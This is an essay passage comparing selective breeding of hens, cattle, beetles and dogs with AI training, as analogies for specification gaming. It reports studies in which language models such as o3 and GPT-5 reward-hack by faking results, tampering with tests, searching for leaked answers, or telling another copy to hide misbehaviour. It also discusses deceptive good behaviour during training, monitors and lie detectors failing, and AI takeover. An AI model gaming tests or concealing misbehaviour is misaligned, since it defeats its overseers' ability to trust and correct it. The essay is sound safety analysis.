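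But this reading is too broad. Under it, specification gaming would include wheat that breeders select on rich soil and farmers sow on poor soil, and cows that are tested in a barn and then sent to a hill. Nothing in those cases resembles a loophole. The good yield on rich soil is real, and so were the hens' eggs, but the results didn't carry over to the new conditions. These cases fit better under Leike and colleagues' separate heading for changes of environment.

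The pecking may also be a case of goal misgeneralization, if hens can be said to have goals. Ian Duncan suggested that fierce pecking is misdirected feeding. A strong drive to feed might help a hen lay well when she is alone but lead her to peck her companions when she is in a group. That drive would then give good results in the test but bad ones in the flock, much as happened with the agent that ran to the end of the level. No one has shown that the commercial hens had such a drive, so this is only a guess. If the link between laying and pecking is genetic but works in some other way, the pecking is a side effect that breeders could not observe in single cages.

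Egg farmers mostly trimmed their hens' beaks, so the strain may have met the company's goal under ordinary farm conditions. It certainly missed Muir's goal of a hen that could live in a group with her beak intact.

The answer for the hens would change if the breeders had ranked them by their own eggs in shared cages, as Yudkowsky assumed. A hen could then have raised her rank by driving others from the feeder, and the case would be much like that of the quail. The evidence that the breeders used single cages comes largely from Muir's recollections and a later account whose dates are hard to reconcile, so it doesn't support a firmer answer than the table's "probably not".

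### Milk, mazes and missing intentions

Dairy cattle raise a different difficulty, because breeders achieved part of their success by letting traits outside the criterion get worse. In the earlier worked example, holding fertility steady slowed progress in milk to 39 percent of its full rate, so under a strict application of the counterfactual test, much of the gain would count as a result of leaving fertility out of the criterion.

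The cows' late conception is still better described as a side effect than as gaming. Farmers wanted milk for its own sake, while the boat's designers cared about the green blocks only as a guide to the course. A farmer who finds out why his cows conceive late still has milk to sell, whereas a programmer who finds out why a sorting program passed its tests has no working program. The case is closer to gaming if breeders really wanted lifetime profit and used milk only as a convenient stand-in, but even then milk accounted for a good part of the profit.

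Wade's beetles and the Qβ RNA don't match specification gaming, because the experimenters wanted nothing beyond the criterion. They were like researchers who study how well an algorithm maximizes a score. If Wade had wanted few beetles of any age, not just few adults, the slow-developing populations would have been a clear case of gaming.

Tryon's rats may match specification gaming, but only if the goal was to breed more intelligent rats. Searle's results make it plausible, but not certain, that hunger or fear affected their scores. The beetles in Muir's doctoral research found a loophole as clear as any in the table, surviving on little food by eating one another, but Muir was not hoping to breed beetles that needed less food.

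Only two of the cases involving organisms are close matches, and neither is well known. Yudkowsky's two cases, the hens and Wade's beetles, both fail the test, for different reasons.

### Does the system know what people want?

Even the close matches differ in an important way from some current AI systems, because neither Muir's quail nor GenProg's programs pursued the score. A quail that blocks the feeder is hungry and doesn't know that Muir will weigh it, though selection changes its line over generations. Some language models seem to represent both the scorer and the user's intention, and still exploit the difference between them.

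METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides the best-known evidence, from tests of OpenAI's model o3. On one task, o3 produced a plan to fake a fast program. When METR then asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. On another task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 attempts. METR contrasts o3 with the racing boat's controller, which had no general knowledge of races and could not have known that it was doing anything wrong.

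METR also found that o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on tasks where it could see the whole scoring function as on METR's larger, general set of tasks. This is consistent with the model using information about the scorer, but METR notes that the first set may also have been harder and that the software around the model differed between the two sets.

METR raises doubts about its own reading. A model might treat an evaluation as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome. METR tried to rule this out by presenting one task as help for scientists, with real consequences, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. But METR concedes that the story was contrived and that the model could probably detect this. On some other tasks, o3 reliably rated its exploits as what the user wanted. Even when a model's later answer shows that it can recognize the user's intention, it may not have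 considered that intention when it acted.

Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-5 may often have cheated because its instructions left unclear which of two conflicting demands to satisfy. Changing the prompt could reduce its cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent, and giving it a way to hand the task back to a person reduced the rate on the harder tasks from 54 percent to 9 percent. But unclear instructions can't explain all of the cheating, since GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 percent of the time even when the prompt asked them only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone.

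Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, disputes how much understanding such behaviour requires. Gui gave nine models 20 difficult repairs to make in large open-source programs, in an environment with no network access and no trace of the official solutions. Nearly every model searched for the solutions anyway. One reasoned that the task resembled a benchmark and that the official repair might still be in its copy of the project. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which made a single search that Gui regards as ordinary engineering. Gui concludes that the searching is a "learned shortcut" that models pick up from training environments that leak answers, and is not a sign of intelligence.

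The searches show a tendency to attempt specification gaming, but they don't meet its definition, which requires the system to satisfy the criterion, because they found nothing. Gui tested no OpenAI models and had no access to the training that supposedly created the shortcut. But *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi's report on its own model, fits the explanation, since it describes a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments. The developers had another agent attack the training environments until it could find no more exploits. Gui still saw the Flash model of the same series search for answers.

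Khalifa and colleagues' small models behaved even more habitually. When one model cheated, it nearly always tampered with the tests, while another always changed the puzzle. A model working out afresh how to satisfy the scorer would presumably vary its methods more. However, these models are far smaller than o3, and Zhong and colleagues found that OpenAI's larger models used several methods on the same kind of task.

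A model can cheat out of habit and still know that the user wanted something else. METR points out that a model gets no reward for its score in an evaluation, so its cheating there must be left over from training. In that respect o3 resembles the quail, which also carry tendencies that past selection favoured. There is good evidence that some models can say what the user wanted and still exploit the gap between that and what is measured, but much weaker evidence that the knowledge helps to cause the exploit.

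Language can change what a model learns from training, and the breeding experiments have no parallel to this. In Jose and Stastny's runs, a sentence in the training prompt changed whether the same exploits led to other misbehaviour, whereas telling a hen that pecking is acceptable would not change what she passes on to her daughters.

Concealment is another, less clear difference. METR reports that the incidents OpenAI shared about GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR would therefore worry more if future models showed fewer such problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Ofria's digital organisms also looked harmless only while he was testing them, and they understood nothing. It is harder to explain how a model could tell another copy what to hide without some understanding.

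## Can lessons from breeding be applied to AI training?

Writers who cite the hens or the beetles as a warning about AI rarely spell out their argument, which has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Selective breeding and AI training both optimize a measured criterion.
2. Selective breeding often produces traits that the breeder did not want.
3. The optimizing causes those traits, not something peculiar to living things.
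4. So AI training will often produce traits that its developers do not want.

The argument needs the third premise, though writers usually leave it unstated. Some causes of trouble in breeding seem peculiar to animals. A cow that puts her energy into milk has less left for conceiving, and a language model has no obvious equivalent of that limited supply of energy. Other causes apply to both breeding and AI training: a criterion can leave out something that matters, a test can differ from ordinary use, and a candidate can pass without having the intended trait.

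The conclusion is also vague. It could mean that developers should expect surprises, or AI systems with dangerous goals. Suppose training leaves 20 important traits unmeasured, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of getting worse. The chance that at least one gets worse is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, but the chance for any particular trait, such as willingness to deceive, is still only 10 percent. A long record of surprises in breeding is therefore much better evidence that AI training will produce surprises than that it will produce any specific danger.

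Dangerous goals in AI also need a separate explanation, because none of the hens, beetles or cows planned anything against their breeders. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarize one, called instrumental convergence. Staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue both even if nobody had selected it to do so. Muir's results with hens are not evidence for or against this argument.

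### How often does breeding go wrong?

A commenter on *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* thought that researchers had designed the hen experiment to bring out the effect, and so disputed how often breeding produces unwanted traits. Muir did choose conditions in which the effect was likely. Such an experiment can show that an effect exists, but not how common it is on farms. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues' altered programming tests make it easy to detect when language models cheat, but don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work.

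The commenter's point about steadily rising yields is stronger. Rising yields are good evidence that selection usually raises what the breeder measures, even though breeders often treat the effects of genes as if they added up. They are much weaker evidence about other traits, because yield records don't include them. Milk records, for example, did not show the Holsteins' declining fertility.

Lists of examples are a poor guide to how often selective breeding goes wrong. Another reader of the hen post described a Swedish researcher who planted only the biggest wheat kernels and, after five generations, had plants with six giant kernels per stalk. The reader gave no source, and people would enjoy repeating the story even if such failures were rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 breeding programmes go badly wrong, and writers retell half of the failures but only one in a hundred of the successes.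 Their readers will hear of 25 failures and about 10 successes, although 95 percent of the programmes worked.

Reviews of measurements show more mixed results than the stories do. Selection for milk raised the risk of some diseases in cows and lowered the risk of others, and estimates suggest that fast-growing pigs do little harm to their penmates. Rauw and colleagues were looking for undesirable effects, so their survey probably overstates the share of side effects that are undesirable. Breeding clearly changes traits that nobody selected, and some of these changes are harmful, but there is little evidence that it often produces anything as bad as the hen deaths in Muir's cages.

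### How does gradient descent differ from selection?

A breeder's main decision about a hen is whether she reproduces, and that decision applies to all her genes at once. Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, and gives each one its own correction. In the simplest version,

new value = old value − step size × slope

A parameter's slope is how fast the error on the training examples rises as that parameter increases. For example, a model might multiply two inputs by parameters *a* and *b* and add the results. If both parameters are 1 and the inputs are 2 and 1, the model answers 3. If the right answer is 2 and the error is measured as half the squared difference, the slopes are 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*. A step size of 0.1 then lowers *a* to 0.8 and *b* to 0.9, and the answer becomes 2.5, half as far from the right answer as before. The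 step changes *a* more because *a* has more influence on the answer.

Selection depends on useful changes turning up. In a model with a million parameters, a small random change to all of them typically alters the error by a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same overall size, and half the time it increases the error. The best of 1,000 random variants would achieve about three thousandths of the gradient step's improvement. Breeding does better than this because animals already carry useful variation and mating recombines it. Still, a hen breeder may get one round of correction a year, while a training run can include many thousands.

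The critic of Yudkowsky and Soares who favours the breeding comparison thinks this difference helps AI developers. According to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, gradient descent should be much better than breeding at removing unwanted behaviour, such as a dog's attacks on strangers. The critic adds that a dog's genome contains no concept of what people want from a companion, whereas a language model can describe what they want in detail. But METR's tests of o3 showed that a model can describe what the user wants and still do something else.

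Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes another difference. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the balance of traits in the next generation. Pope is writing about natural selection, but breeders have the same problem. Someone who wants gentle dogs can select only the genes that make a puppy more likely to grow up gentle. Training a model, by contrast, makes lasting changes to the parameters that produce its behaviour.

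All this makes gradient descent better at reducing the measured error, but doesn't ensure that developers measure the right thing. The small random changes that selection keeps also point, on average, in the direction that improves the score fastest. Both methods will therefore follow a faulty criterion, gradient descent more efficiently. For example, according to the critic, models that should guide distressed users back to reality sometimes endorse their delusions instead, because developers also train models to be enjoyable to talk to.

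Reinforcement learning is closer to breeding than the two-parameter example is, because the developer scores what the model produces without supplying the right answer. Training cannot reward a good answer that the model never produces, much as a breeder cannot select a variant that no hen carries.

Developers can also read every parameter of a model and test identical copies in invented situations, which breeders can't do with hens. But being able to read the parameters doesn't mean understanding them. In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir argues that the opacity of trained systems "has no analogue among bridge or engine designs", because gradient descent does the detailed engineering. Boudry and Friederich find an analogue in breeding. For most of history, breeders didn't know the molecular basis of inheritance, and potato varieties sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active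 again. Boudry and Friederich argue that opaque products don't make selection blind, since people still choose what to keep. They are right, but the potatoes show that choosing deliberately doesn't prevent unintended results.

### Are dogs a reason for optimism?

Boudry and Friederich reply to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, pass features on to their successors, and compete with differing success. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, he expected it to produce selfish AI.

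The philosophers answer that dogs meet the same conditions. People killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so selection favoured meekness. They think the important difference is who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop and release. The philosophers therefore regard AI systems as domesticated.

Dogs are good evidence that selection can shape a disposition. The critic reports that dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting cortisol, a stress hormone, than wolves, and that many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Belyaev's foxes became tame within decades. But the dogs and the hens are both memorable cases, one a success and the other a failure, and people do not keep the species that never became tame.

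Boudry (2025) acknowledges in *The Selfish Machine* that domestication also has limits. Dogs still bite, and cattle and pigs still struggle against slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. AI systems have no wild ancestors, which may make them easier to domesticate. But a language model does inherit traits from the human writing it first learns to predict. The critic notes that such a model can imitate hostile characters from its training data even if it has memorized a document describing the values its developers want.

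A domesticated animal need not be safe. Boudry and Friederich use "domesticated" to mean only that humans control reproduction, so the term covers the American Bully XL, a breed that people selected for aggression, and would cover AI weapons that an army selected for killing. They also consider whether commercial competition might push developers toward dangerous systems. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. Competition can therefore reward safety when customers can recognize a failure. A model's hidden tendency is easier to miss than a plane crash, and Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can fail in many more ways than an aircraft.

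It is even harder to infer from dogs how a friendly disposition would work in something far more capable. The critic imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with owners who love them and play with them more than people ever could. The dogs' present good behaviour would not be enough to prevent this, though breeders might prevent it by selecting for better goals as the dogs grew more intelligent.

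A system might also behave well only while people can correct it. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, called this the "King Lear problem" on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. Lear gives his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him most, and they treat him badly once he has given up his power. His test rewards declarations of love, which a disloyal daughter can make as easily as a loyal one.

Boudry and Friederich consider a similar objection and find it close to circular, since an AI system would hide selfish aims from its breeders only if it already had them. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, who needs selection to explain where the selfishness comes from, but it doesn't answer Shulman. In his example, the system may care about some change in the world rather than its own survival, but it still has a reason to behave well in training, because gradient descent would otherwise alter its goal.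 Boudry and Friederich accept that their argument does not rule out other forms of deception.

Shulman was still fairly hopeful, putting the risk of an AI takeover at one in four or one in five. One of his reasons was that people can review a random sample of a model's outputs and train on what they find, which changes every later copy. If a fraction *p* of outputs is bad, the chance that 1,000 samples include at least one is

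1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

The chance that a random sample of 1,000 outputs includes at least one bad one is over 99.9 percent if one output in a hundred is bad, 63 percent if one in a thousand is, and only 0.1 percent if one in a million is. Sampling therefore usually catches common faults but is likely to miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Shulman wants developers to create such situations, including some that look unsupervised but are not. He admits that a model that is honest except when it is certain of escaping detection would be very hard to tell from an honest one.

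### What can a breeder do that natural selection cannot?

People can recognize a bad result and change the selection criterion, which natural selection can't do because it has no intentions. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope's advice to developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". One reader asked what would happen if someone deliberately rewarded bad actions. Selecting fighting dogs for aggression made them more aggressive, which suggests that an AI rewarded for bad actions would learn to take them.

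Developers can also break Pope's rule by accident. Shulman's example is the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle that most people get wrong. If human raters mark the correct answer as a mistake, they teach the model to say what raters believe instead of what is true. Following the rule may not be enough either, since breeders who tested each hen by itself never rewarded pecking but still got hens that pecked.

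Revising the criterion also takes time, as it did with fertility in the American dairy index. One reader of the hen post recommended catching mistakes before release, as microbiologists do. Microbiologists test 20 or 100 of the mutants that survive selection and keep only the few that turned out as intended.

Such tests work best when they have different weaknesses. Suppose 10 percent of candidates have a hidden fault, and a test catches nine in ten of these while passing every sound candidate. About 1.1 percent of the survivors will still be faulty. Repeating the test may remove none of them, because they are the ones it misses. A second test that independently catches nine in ten would reduce the share to about 0.1 percent.

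Training a model against a test can make the test stop working. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, suggested that a person shocked whenever a lie detector caught them would learn to lie better. In the second part of his interview on the podcast, Shulman proposed that researchers train a model to claim that the sky is green while a detector monitors its internal activity, and see whether the detector eventually fails. Patel had already raised Yudkowsky's objection that researchers could barely interpret a few of a network's artificial neurons. Shulman replied that ordinary training does not shape a network's internals to resist inspection, so a working detector seemed possible to him.

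People can revise a selection criterion only while they control the animals or AI systems being selected. Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems that copied themselves without supervision to animals that have gone feral, and agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems could favour selfishness and dominance. A poultry breeder can often recover from a failure by returning to an older line. Shulman warns that some failures with very capable AI might be impossible to undo, so developers would have to experiment on weaker systems and apply the results to stronger ones. Poultry breeders also applied results from one setting to another when they tested hens alone for use in groups.
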